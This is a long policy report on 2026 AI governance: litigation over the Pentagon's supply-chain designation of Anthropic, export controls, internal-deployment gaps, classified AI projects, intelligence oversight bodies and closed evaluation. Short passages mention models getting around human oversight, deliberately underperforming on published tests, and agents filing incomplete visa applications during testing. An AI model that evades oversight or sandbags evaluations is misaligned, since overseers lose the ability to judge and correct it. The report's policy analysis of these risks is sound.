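Judge Rita Lin in California ruled on the 2010 law on 27 August. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memo whose author feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic presented uncontradicted evidence that it could not reach a model once the department had installed it. The department also tested each new version before using it. The record described no less intrusive measure that officials had considered, and the government conceded that it made procedural errors.

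The government's conduct also undermined its claim. On 4 March, two days after the date on the memo, its author emailed Anthropic about a new contract and wrote "I think we are very close here". The department had given the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

Lin held that the measures against Anthropic were unlawful retaliation for its criticism of the government, and that the company should have had a hearing before it lost business. She also found the designation arbitrary and outside the statute, which does not let the Secretary bar contractors from dealing with a company on unrelated work. She agreed that the department could buy its AI from any supplier it chose.

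The appeals court in Washington reviewed the 2018 exclusion and in April refused to suspend it while the case continued. However, NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* quotes the judges as saying that the petition raised "novel and difficult questions", including what counts as urgent enough to shorten the procedure. According to MeriTalk, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against judicial management of military procurement "during an active military conflict".

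On 25 September the court ruled for the government. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding a security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). According to *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), from the conservative site RedState, the majority held that deliberately training Claude to refuse some tasks is manipulation under the 2018 law, even with "noble intentions". The California ruling could also stand, because the 2010 law requires an adversary and the 2018 law does not.

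Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". The majority has a practical point, since a supplier's honesty does not help a commander whose software will not carry out an order in battle. But almost every supplier deliberately limits how its product works, as when a printer maker blocks other companies' ink. On the majority's reading, an honest supplier's main protection is the government's duty to consider less intrusive measures, and the obvious one here was to buy a different model.

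On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Meanwhile, the Department of War can exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for the department.

Because the Administrative Procedure Act applied in the California case, Lin could ask whether the designation had a reasoned basis. The export statute's exemption from the Act would have prevented a judge from reviewing Lutnick's letter on that ground, although Anthropic could still have claimed retaliation.

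### OpenAI's limited release

On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly reopened access to Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Protect Democracy says OpenAI agreed to this at the government's request, without a public order.

The request worked much like a licence requirement, because it gave the government a say in who could use the model. But because OpenAI agreed to a request, it had no decision to appeal, and customers left off the list had no order to challenge in court. There is no public evidence that officials threatened OpenAI, but they had little need to, since its main competitor had lost its two best models two weeks earlier.

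An informal request can still be the better option. OpenAI kept control of its release and could negotiate the terms, and no customer lost a tool it was already using. With an informal request, however, outsiders cannot tell whether the government asked every developer for the same precautions.

### Speed and discretion against reasons and appeal

The case for acting by private letter is strongest when a danger can spread in hours. If a jailbreak did make a public chatbot capable of skilled hacking, a month of public comment would give attackers a month to use it, and publishing the evidence could teach them the method. Christakis accepts in *The Anthropic episode* that the directive may have reflected a legitimate cybersecurity concern, but says it may also have been misguided or disproportionate. A directive issued by letter can also be lifted quickly, as this one was after 18 days.

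Acting hastily can also weaken security. The organisations that lost access to Mythos 5 were using it to find flaws before attackers did. The R Street Institute argues that all software has vulnerabilities that need patching, and that the government should not be able to switch software off whenever one is found. In Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, a supporter of AI oversight calls export control the "least answerable instrument" the administration had.

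Many critics of the order accept that the government should be able to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic also says it should, provided that the process is fair, set by statute and based on technical facts. The European Union's AI Office can demand access to models and evaluate them, and *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that this power has a published legal basis. Developers there can at least read the conditions before they launch a model.

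The need to act quickly is a poor reason never to explain a decision, because the explanation can come later. Officials could have blocked Fable 5 on the Friday and given Anthropic their evidence on the Monday, in a closed meeting if necessary. The 2018 procurement law similarly requires an agency to hear the company and reconsider after an urgent exclusion. The export statute has no equivalent step for an "is informed" letter, so the department could choose the timing and content of any explanation.

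## AI projects that are classified or never released

The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June 2026 named two Anthropic models, both already released. It would not have covered a more capable model that only Anthropic's staff could use, even if that model had no security label. Many duties on AI developers also leave out unreleased models, because they begin when a company releases or sells a model. A reviewer should therefore check whether a duty ever applied to a project before asking whether a label removed it.

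### Models that stay inside the company

Internal deployment often starts long before release. Pistillo notes that OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. Kwon and Casper explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) that internal models often have fewer safeguards, because companies trust their employees more than strangers. An internal research model might also be able to do things a public chatbot cannot, such as run code on the company's servers or start training its own successor.

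AI systems can affect people outside the company even during testing. Between May and August 2026, Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing, according to a New York Times report cited in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. Nobody was hurt, so the state laws on frontier models would probably not have required Anthropic to report the incident.

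Kwon and Casper compared the EU's AI Act and its code of practice with the laws of California and New York and a bill in Congress. They found that it is often unclear when internal use starts to count under these rules. Both state laws require large developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively internally", but neither defines "extensively". A week's trial by ten engineers probably would not count and writing most of the company's code probably would, but staff may come to rely on a model so gradually that nobody can say when the review was due.

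Companies also keep changing their internal models. If a company tests a model in January, then retrains it on the company's own code and connects it to new tools in February, by March the model may be able to do things that the January tests didn't cover. Under the state laws and the EU code, the company largely decides whether a change is big enough to require a new disclosure.

Regulators also have little chance of discovering problems with an internal model themselves. Customers, researchers and rivals notice when a public model misbehaves, but they never see an internal one. A federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would let the Energy Department demand a developer's code and model weights. But the department would have to know which company to ask, and the bill's ban on non-compliant models would apply only when a model leaves the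 developer's custody.

Kwon and Casper accept that research and ordinary use are hard to separate, and that companies have real trade secrets to protect. They also point out that other industries have obligations well before they sell anything. A drug company must give the US regulator its plans before it tests a drug on people, and nuclear plants have government inspectors on site.

### How EU and state rules treat internal use

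The AI Act does not expressly say whether it covers internal use. Its duties on general-purpose models begin when a developer places a model on the market. Recital 97 also treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Pistillo argues that this would cover most internal use at frontier companies, since a model needs tools and permissions around it to do much useful work.

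The same recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that helps build the next commercial model seems fairly essential to a product, though a developer could dispute that.

A developer might instead rely on the Act's exclusion for AI made solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads this exclusion narrowly, using a distinction from EU chemicals law between small experiments under controlled conditions and work to develop or scale up a product. Under that distinction, a deliberately flawed model that researchers build to study deception could be exempt, but a model that speeds up the company's product research would not be. The comparison is sensible, but it comes from a different statute and does not bind a court.

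Under the EU code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, a detailed report on a model is due only when the developer places it on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that for a purely internal model, the AI Office would mainly see a general description of the company's safety procedures, plus reports of serious incidents. If Pistillo's reading of Recital 97 is right, the detailed report would often be due for internal models too.

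California and New York require large developers to publish a safety plan that explains how they assess the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Developers must also send officials a confidential summary every quarter. According to Kwon and Casper, officials receive neither the underlying test data nor any means of checking the summary. New York also requires large developers to register, but the registration doesn't identify their models.

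The $500 million revenue threshold in these laws leaves another gap, because a company that raises billions from investors, trains a very capable model and sells nothing would not have to produce the safety plan or the quarterly summaries.

### The undisclosed-models loophole

In *Under the Radar*, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, makes a similar complaint about the federal measures of June 2026. It supports both the voluntary testing framework and the export controls on Anthropic, but says they do not cover what it calls undisclosed models, which only a developer's staff can use. It estimates that in early 2026 these models were about two months ahead of the best public ones.

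The 30-day window in Executive Order 14409 is counted back from the day trusted partners receive a model, so no window can be set for a model that the developer never plans to share. The order does let officials and developers work out whether a model still "under development" is covered, but the institute says it is unclear whether this gives the government access to the model at that stage. As Nolan reported, officials asked companies for models that were almost ready to launch, which would leave out the months of internal use before that.

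The export controls had a similar gap. The institute cites reports that a successor to Mythos finished training in late June and faced no controls. If so, foreign employees whom the letter barred from Mythos 5 could have used a better model. The institute also mentions Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. It has never released a model, so the government has nothing to examine.

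The institute's best argument is that a foreign government that steals a model American agencies have never seen gains hacking abilities that nobody defending American networks has had a chance to prepare for. Its worry about foreign employees relies on a rough estimate that "perhaps as much as 50%" of researchers at the top companies are unvetted Chinese nationals.

The institute offers three possible fixes:

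- Officials could interpret the existing voluntary framework to include internal models, with access starting as soon as a model matches or beats the company's previous best on the classified benchmark.
- The President could make such access compulsory for the top companies.
- Companies could report regularly, perhaps monthly, on their internal models' test scores, computing power and security weaknesses. This could be voluntary or compulsory.

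The compulsory versions would need a legal basis, and the institute does not name one. Executive Order 14409 cannot supply it, because the section that creates the framework rules out mandatory licensing and preclearance. The trigger could also be awkward to apply. A model improves throughout training, so a company might beat its own record every few days, and officials would have to specify which version they wanted. Monthly reports avoid that problem and would probably be the easiest to introduce. All three fixes would inform the government but not the public.

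### Three projects compared

The effect of a security label depends on who builds the model and who uses it. The table compares a commercial model that also has a defence customer, a model that a company trains under a classified contract and sells to no one else, and a model that a government laboratory builds and owns. The EU rows assume a European developer working for an EU government, and the US rows assume an American developer working for the US government. Both companies are assumed to be large enough for the main state duties to apply.

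| Duty | Commercial model with a defence customer | Classified contract, no other customers | Government laboratory's own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks | Remains, because the model has civilian users | Unclear, because the security exclusion mentions AI systems but not models | Probably removed, because the laboratory does not market the model |
| EU: give documents and incident reports to the AI Office | Remains, though the state may justify withholding particular secrets | Unclear for the same reason, with a stronger case for withholding test results | Probably removed for the same reason |
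| US states: publish a safety plan | Remains, with redactions allowed | Redacted where the plan would reveal classified methods | Removed, because states cannot regulate the federal government directly |
| US states: publish a report on a new model | Remains for the public model; unclear for a special military version | Redacted, because the company supplies the model to a third party but cannot publish classified results | Removed |
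| US states: tell officials about serious incidents and internal-use risks | Remains | Remains for unclassified facts; unclear in California if the contract forbids reporting | Removed |
| US federal: release agency records on request | Redacted; the developer's own files are outside the law | Redacted, perhaps completely | Remains, subject to the usual exemptions |

AI developers already usually supply the government with special versions of models they also sell commercially. Fortune (2026) reports that the Pentagon offers its staff special versions of ChatGPT and Grok for sensitive but unclassified work. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes early deployments of frontier models tuned for military use. These arrangements do not change a developer's obligations for the version it sells to everyone else.

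Under the state laws, a developer's safety plan sets out how the company decides whether it has modified a model enough to need new disclosures. A military version that refuses fewer requests might behave quite differently from the model in the public report, but the company would use its own criteria to decide whether that version required disclosure.

A dispute over OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon shows how little outsiders can establish about what was agreed. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a heavily redacted document that called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept obtained it through a freedom of information lawsuit that sought only final contracts. OpenAI says the document was an early draft and that the company rejected the phrase. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document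 was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours, so The Intercept could not be sure that it had the actual contract.

The Pentagon has been planning secure sites where companies could train AI models on classified data, according to The Decoder, which cites MIT Technology Review. Until then, models could process classified documents but could not be trained on them. Company staff would need clearances to see the data. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* adds that the models trained this way would be separate versions for military use.

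A model trained on classified material might repeat part of a surveillance report in its answers, which is a good reason to restrict access to it. People with security clearances can still run the same tests. The secrecy also affects only the training that used classified material. If the company starts from a commercial model, all the ordinary requirements still apply to that model, so most of the dangerous abilities would still have gone through ordinary evaluation. The government could keep the whole project out of view only by paying for a frontier model to be trained from scratch.

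The government laboratory project comes closest to falling outside the AI rules altogether. State laws cannot apply to it, and no federal statute appears to require a laboratory to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities before using it. But private contractors run most of the Energy Department's laboratories, so a state might try to treat the contractor as the developer. The contractor would answer that it was doing federal work at a federal site.

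A government agency's records are subject to the Freedom of Information Act, unlike those of a private company that does not release its model. The public might still know almost nothing about a secret laboratory project, because the agency could refuse to confirm that it exists.

### Proposals for a government-led project

Several people have proposed that the US government build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that equals or exceeds people at all kinds of intellectual work. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI first. Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025) reports that Energy Secretary Chris Wright described the global AI race as the "new Manhattan Project".

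SCSP, a think tank set up by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, suggested putting an AGI computing cluster on a military base in its *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team*. A general would lead the project and the President's AI czar would oversee it. In *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that alarming demonstrations of AI would change the mood in Washington around 2026 or 2027 and lead to a government project.

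By contrast, Schmidt, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argued in 2025 that the United States should not pursue AGI through a government-backed project of this kind (Nusca, 2025).

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no position on whether such a project should exist, but describes in detail how it could be overseen. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to create a board of technical experts with the power to approve or block the training of new models. Project staff would have to report to the board at regular intervals, after each large increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed an ability on a fixed list. She would also add a specialised internal audit to normal government oversight, because she thinks some of the worst risks could arise during training, before anyone outside has used the model.

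Most of this review would happen inside the project, which suits classified work. A board with legal power to stop a training run would be stronger than the advisory board that monitors the nuclear weapons plants. But the public would have to trust that the board with this power was doing its job.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) covers the security, ownership and funding of a national project. The report has redactions, and Harris and Harris randomised the length of the gaps so that readers cannot tell how much is missing.

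The government might also take control without building anything. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests it could use the Defense Production Act to make companies accept defence contracts and direct the supply of computing power. If the government's project took most of the chips, other companies could no longer train frontier models. She notes that lawyers dispute whether the Act goes that far, particularly without approval from Congress or the courts.

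#### What officials have done so far

The government has not announced any classified project to build a frontier model. A secret project is hard to rule out, though it would need chips and electricity in quantities that tend to attract attention.

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, is the closest public counterpart to a classified AI project. Officials compare its urgency to the Manhattan Project's, but they announced it openly and awarded its funding through a competition. According to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), the Energy Department chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications in July 2026. Universities lead 168 of them and national laboratories lead 87. The programme aims to use AI for research on subjects such as fusion and new materials, rather than train a larger chatbot.

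In October 2026 Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. MeriTalk reports that its task is to coordinate AI strategy and recommend how to oversee the technology, although its name and leader might suggest a secret programme. Its recommendations are due within 120 days, by early February 2027. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) says that the force will consult groups including consumers, religious organisations and AI companies. The force could end up adding a reporting duty, since Clayton is considering mandatory incident reports.

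### Signs that a label is there to avoid a duty

There appears to be no documented case of an AI developer moving a project under a security label to escape a safety duty. Neither Kwon and Casper nor the America First Policy Institute reports one, although both were looking for gaps in the rules. This is only modestly reassuring, because most of the duties are new and a developer can already avoid many of them by not releasing a model.

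The timing of a contract could be a warning sign. Suppose a company starts training a model with its own money in September 2026. In December, shortly before New York's law takes effect, it signs a contract with a federal agency and declares the whole training run confidential. The date alone would not prove much, since agencies sign contracts for many reasons, including budget deadlines. A reviewer should find out what changed when the company signed. If the agency supplied secret data or moved the work to a classified network, there is something new to protect. If the same engineers kept using the same data and computers, and the model later appeared in a commercial product, the contract probably served mainly to hide the training run.

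It would also matter whether the company kept testing, because a developer can protect its secrets by running its usual evaluations and keeping the results confidential. Cancelling the evaluations saves the developer work and avoids bad news without making any secret safer.

A reviewer should also ask who wanted the confidentiality clause. If the agency insisted on it and can point to a classification decision, the clause probably has a security purpose. That is more doubtful if the developer's lawyers proposed it and it covers safety results that the agency never asked to keep secret. The negotiating drafts would help show who wanted the clause, though an outsider might have to sue to get them. The question is more pressing because California makes an exception for conflicting federal contract terms.

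Some proposals openly use security provisions to get data centres permitted faster. The think tank IFP (2025) recommended that the government use the emergency, national security and classified-information provisions of environmental law for this purpose, along with the national security exemption in the Endangered Species Act. SCSP also gave faster permits as a reason to build on a military base. A data centre may well have secrets, such as the layout of its defences, but neither proposal uses them to justify the faster permits, and neither would exempt the AI models inside from testing.

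## Replacing the lost oversight and drafting narrower exemptions

When a security label hides an AI project from the public, people with security clearances can still check it. The United States and the United Kingdom both have bodies whose members can read classified information on the public's behalf. Anyone who drafts an exemption should know how well those bodies work before relying on them.

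### The bodies that review secret work

Congress set up its two intelligence committees in 1976 and 1977, after investigations found that the intelligence agencies had spied on Americans. By law, the President must keep them "fully and currently informed". The committees can question officials in private and influence the agencies' budgets. But they depend heavily on what the agencies tell them, and members cannot freely discuss it. At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, "not wittingly". Wyden knew from secret briefings that this was wrong, but he could not say so publicly.

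Inspectors general work inside the agencies and can demand records and interview staff. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general reported 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to the Trump campaign. A secret surveillance court had approved all four applications. But a president can remove inspectors general. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons the law requires. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. The heads of several security agencies can also stop an inspector general's investigation on national security grounds if they tell Congress.

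In the United Kingdom, the Intelligence and Security Committee examines the intelligence agencies' policies, spending and past operations. Its nine members come from both houses of Parliament. The prime minister nominates them and can remove sensitive material from their reports. The committee sent Prime Minister Boris Johnson its report on Russian interference in October 2019, but the public could not read it until July 2020, after a general election.

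The UK's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, has more control over individual operations. When a minister signs a warrant to intercept someone's calls, the commissioner or another judge on his staff must normally approve it before it takes effect. The commissioner's office also inspects the agencies afterwards, but an inspection can miss what an agency does not mention. In 2019 MI5 admitted to the commissioner that it had been storing intercepted data without proper safeguards, which some of its staff had known for years.

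The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board comes closest to an independent panel with both a clearance and a duty to inform the public. It has five seats, and no more than three members may belong to the same party. It has had only one member since early 2025, when Trump removed its Democrats. The Record reports that without three members the board cannot open or close a project, though its staff can continue work it had already approved. The remaining member, Republican Beth Williams, told a conference in February 2025 that the board was still "open for business", according to Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers*.

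In April 2026, shortly before Section 702 was due to expire, the board's staff published a report on the law, which lets agencies collect foreigners' communications without a warrant. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reports that the staff praised the law's value and warned that the FBI might be searching the data for information about Americans too rarely. The staff may be right, but a full board would have included members from the other party, who could have published a dissent.

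Two of the removed members sued. A judge ruled in their favour in May 2025 (Nextgov, *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body*, 2025), but an appeals court suspended that ruling in July (D.C. Circuit, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025). The court reasoned that the board's statute does not expressly limit the President's power to remove members (Bloomberg Law, *Trump's Firing of Federal Privacy Board Democrats Reinstated*). At a hearing in November 2026, the members' lawyer replied that Congress had moved the board out of the President's office to make it independent (Mathur-Ashton, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*, 2026). Williams's term was due to end in January 2026, and members may stay for up to a year afterwards, so the board could soon have no members.

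Even with all its seats filled, the board would be poorly suited to overseeing frontier AI. Its statutory role is to review measures against terrorism, and most tests of an AI model's hacking ability have no particular connection with terrorism.

### Collecting everyone's telephone records

The NSA's bulk collection of American telephone records is a good test of secret oversight because it had several overseers, and a panel with security clearances later checked what the programme had achieved.

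The collection began in late 2001 on President George W. Bush's orders. In May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears surveillance requests in secret, approved it under section 215 of the Patriot Act, a provision that let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation. The court renewed its order about every 90 days. Phone companies had to hand over the numbers, time and length of nearly every call, though not what anyone said. The NSA kept the records for five years.

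The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014) explains how analysts searched the records. One of 22 designated officials first had to find reasonable suspicion that a number was associated with terrorism. An analyst could then retrieve every number in contact with it, every number in contact with those, and every number one step further out. If each number has 100 contacts and none overlap, one search reaches just over a million numbers.

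The surveillance court supervised the programme, and the intelligence committees knew about it. The public learned of it only in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked a court order to the Guardian. The court had approved the programme in 2006 but did not write an opinion explaining why section 215 allowed the collection until August 2013. It had heard only from the government's lawyers, and former judges of the court told the board that opposing arguments would have helped them greatly in deciding on new programmes.

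A week after the leak, thirteen senators asked the board to investigate. It reported in January 2014 that section 215 did not authorise the programme. The records had no connection to any particular investigation when the NSA collected them, and the board thought that treating everyone's calls as "relevant" made the word meaningless. The statute also allowed the FBI, not the NSA, to obtain records, and did not provide for daily deliveries of records that did not yet exist.

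The board also examined whether the programme worked. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counter-terrorism investigation. In seven years they had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. The records also provided extra leads on known suspects, though these mostly duplicated the FBI's own work, and helped to show that some foreign plots had no American connection. The board found no evidence of deliberate abuse.

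Free Government Information lists dissenting statements by two of the five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook. Both considered the government's reading of the law reasonable. Brand also argued that the programme might show its full value only when the country faced another large plot. Her argument is a fair warning against judging a precaution by the attacks it has already stopped, but it could also justify collecting almost anything indefinitely.

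A federal appeals court agreed in May 2015 that section 215 did not authorise the programme, which Congress replaced the following month. Under the new law, phone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed a court order to obtain those within two steps of a suspect's number. The law also let the surveillance court hear from outside lawyers in novel cases, as the board had recommended.

The NSA still received 151 million records in 2016, 534 million in 2017 and 434 million in 2018, including duplicates, according to a later study by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. The 2018 records concerned more than 19 million phone numbers. Fifteen intelligence reports cited the records, and only two gave the FBI information it did not already have, according to Setzer's (2020) summary of the study, *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report*. After one of those two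 reports, the FBI vetted a person and took no further action. The other led to a foreign intelligence investigation. The NSA suspended the programme in early 2019 over compliance problems.

The board succeeded where earlier overseers had not, partly because it asked for evidence of results and could publish its findings. It says that the government's classification review did not change its analysis. Three weeks after the board published its report, its members answered questions in public, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *The Report of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2014) records. But the board began its inquiry only after a leak, and it had no members from January 2008 to August 2012.

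*PCLOB Declines to Release Report on Surveillance-Related Order* (Herchenroeder, 2020) reports that in 2020 the board refused to release a study of another surveillance order because intelligence officials had directed it not to. A law that relies on a similar panel should therefore specify who decides what the panel may publish, and let the panel challenge that decision.

### Separate AI rules for national security systems

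US agencies have one set of rules for AI in their ordinary work and another for AI in national security systems, which are the computer systems they use for intelligence, military command, weapons or classified information. An ordinary Army payroll system does not count.

M-25-21, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, requires agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, assess its effects and keep monitoring it. Agencies must also publish a yearly list of their AI uses. These requirements do not apply to national security systems.

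President Biden had issued rules for those systems in October 2024 in National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25). AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* notes that NSM-25 applied mainly to the government and not to private companies. An accompanying framework banned some uses, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or removing humans from critical steps in a decision to use nuclear weapons. For other high-impact uses, agencies had to assess the risks, test the system and keep an inventory. The public could read these rules, but not the inventories or a classified annex.

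On 5 June 2026 President Trump replaced NSM-25 "and associated guidance" with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum says that earlier rules had slowed the adoption of AI and made the government dependent on single suppliers. It tells agencies to adopt the most advanced models quickly, from several suppliers. Agencies must test the models and make sure that no company can, without the government's approval, disable or materially change a system the military depends on.

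NSPM-11 also forbids agencies from using AI to censor speech or conduct unlawful surveillance, and holds commanders and agency heads responsible. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) calls these assurances lip service. They are less specific than the bans they replaced, because a ban on unlawful surveillance only repeats existing law. But the memorandum also ordered a detailed policy for national security systems, due by 3 September 2026, that should match the civilian rules "to the extent appropriate". How much protection remains depends on that policy, which NSPM-11 does not require anyone to publish.

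A further set of testing methods was due by 3 October, and officials can publish those "where appropriate". There is also a new classified annex.

NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but lets them make exceptions. An exception can last no more than a year, and the head of the agency must personally report it in writing within 30 days. These limits are sensible, but the reports go to two of the President's advisers, and the memorandum does not require anyone to tell Congress.

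### Why clearance may not be enough

In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, argues that AI makes secret government work harder to oversee. The public already cannot see inside national security agencies, and if those agencies rely on AI, even people with full access may be unable to work out why a system produced a particular result.

Suppose an intelligence agency's system estimates a 91 percent chance that a man belongs to an armed group. In an older case, a member of the intelligence committee could read the informant's statement behind such a claim and ask whether the informant had a grudge. Now the file may contain only a number and a list of data sources, and the analyst who acted on it may know no more than the committee does.

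Deeks worries that officials will find it harder to show that their decisions are lawful, well founded and open to correction. She has suggested treating the riskiest uses of AI somewhat like covert action, which the President must personally approve and report to Congress. This would make the President responsible, but the President might not understand the system any better than the analyst does.

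Testing offers a partial answer. An evaluator can check how often people who scored 91 really belonged to the group, or whether a man's score changes when only his surname is changed, without being able to explain the score. The telephone programme suggests that Deeks's second problem is not always the main one. Anyone with access could understand how the call database worked, yet for seven years no one argued against it before the court.

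### The case for closed evaluation

The strongest reason to test a model in secret is that a good test produces dangerous information. A report may describe unrepaired flaws, the order in which to attack a network's machines, and the warnings that the defenders missed. Even a list of failed attempts can save an attacker weeks of work.

Publishing a test can also ruin it. Developers train models on text from the internet, so a published exam and its answers may end up in the next model's training data. That model could then score well without being safer. A developer could also deliberately train a model to fall short on any published test, as Hickok warned about the federal benchmark.

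Testers with security clearances can ask better questions. Someone has to compare a model's advice on building a nuclear weapon with classified designs to find out whether it is correct. Government nuclear specialists tested Anthropic's models this way in 2024 and 2025. They also worked with the company to build a filter that, according to Anthropic, distinguished dangerous nuclear questions from harmless ones with 96 percent accuracy in early tests. Independent academics could not have done all of this work with public information.

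Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, agrees that the government's intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computers are real advantages. But she warns that using them to evaluate models will require clearances and data-sharing arrangements that do not yet exist in a usable form, and that sharing secret material may be harder than gathering it.

Secrecy can also make a developer more honest, because a company that expects its worst test result to appear in a newspaper may test less or share less with the government.

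These are good reasons to hide test questions, attack methods and unrepaired flaws, but they don't explain why the government would hide how many models it tested, how long the tests took or who may appeal. De Mooy (2026) similarly argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, an essay on the secret federal testing framework, that classification should cover technical findings but not the existence, length or outcome of a review. Outcomes are the hardest of these to publish, because announcing that a model failed its cyber test also shows thieves which model to steal. That may justify delaying the announcement until the developer has secured the model, but it doesn't justify withholding it permanently.

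### The companies' accord

Six companies (Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI) signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026 that would replace some of the missing oversight. Under the terms quoted in the Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company will monitor its models during training and use, including for signs that they are entering other people's computer systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, an independent outside auditor or evaluator will check it again, and an independent board committee will receive the reports.

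On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on dates, according to CNA (2026). Each company is to form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to hold the first board review of compliance by the same date.

The accord has advantages over the state laws on frontier models. Its audits should begin about a year before Illinois requires any, and its monitoring starts during training, long before a public release. But auditors report alarming findings to the company that hired them, and the published terms do not entitle the public or a regulator to see the audits. The terms also set no penalty for a company that misses a date or withdraws. The accord acknowledges that it may make sense to turn these steps into law later.

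A reviewer should therefore treat the accord as a promise that still needs to be verified. After 31 December, the reviewer can reasonably ask each company who its auditor is, what the auditor may read and whether anyone outside the company will receive the findings, all of which the company can answer without revealing secrets.

### Choices in drafting an exemption

De Mooy says that a developer, a customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer five questions about the federal framework: what makes a model subject to review, how long a review can last, who gets early access and why, how a developer can contest a decision, and what the public will learn. The same questions apply to other security exemptions, because the answers are rules and can usually be public.

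A drafter should normally exempt information about an activity from disclosure but keep the duty to test. Testing costs money and creates a secret file that somebody could steal. It may be wasteful for a weapon that the military already tests thoroughly, in which case the law can accept the military test instead.

The Tshwane Principles, which 22 organisations published in 2013 after consulting more than 500 experts, offer useful wording for rules on secrecy. They put the burden of justifying secrecy on the government, set time limits and give independent overseers access to secret material. They also set a strong presumption in favour of disclosing information about some subjects, including serious human rights violations and dangers to public health. They do not bind any state, and they cover secrecy in much more detail than exemptions from safety rules.

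De Mooy points out that export rules have long published the encryption key length or computer performance that triggers a control, while officials kept their own methods secret. A frontier AI law could do the same with a threshold for training computation. However, a developer could stay just under a published threshold or improve a model cheaply after training. De Mooy therefore wants the threshold to be only a first screen, combined with capability tests and a power to update the criteria.

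A named official outside the project is a better choice than the developer to certify what is too dangerous to publish. The developer can decide fastest, but it also has the most to gain from hiding a bad result. Officials, however, may be slow and may approve whatever a useful contractor asks for. As a compromise, the developer could withhold a passage for 30 days while the official decides.

NSPM-11's one-year limit on exceptions is a good model for certificates, but renewals can become routine, as they have for secret patents. Requiring fresh reasons and a different official's signature for each renewal would help. The drawback is that officials would spend time renewing certificates for secrets that obviously stay dangerous for decades, such as weapon designs.

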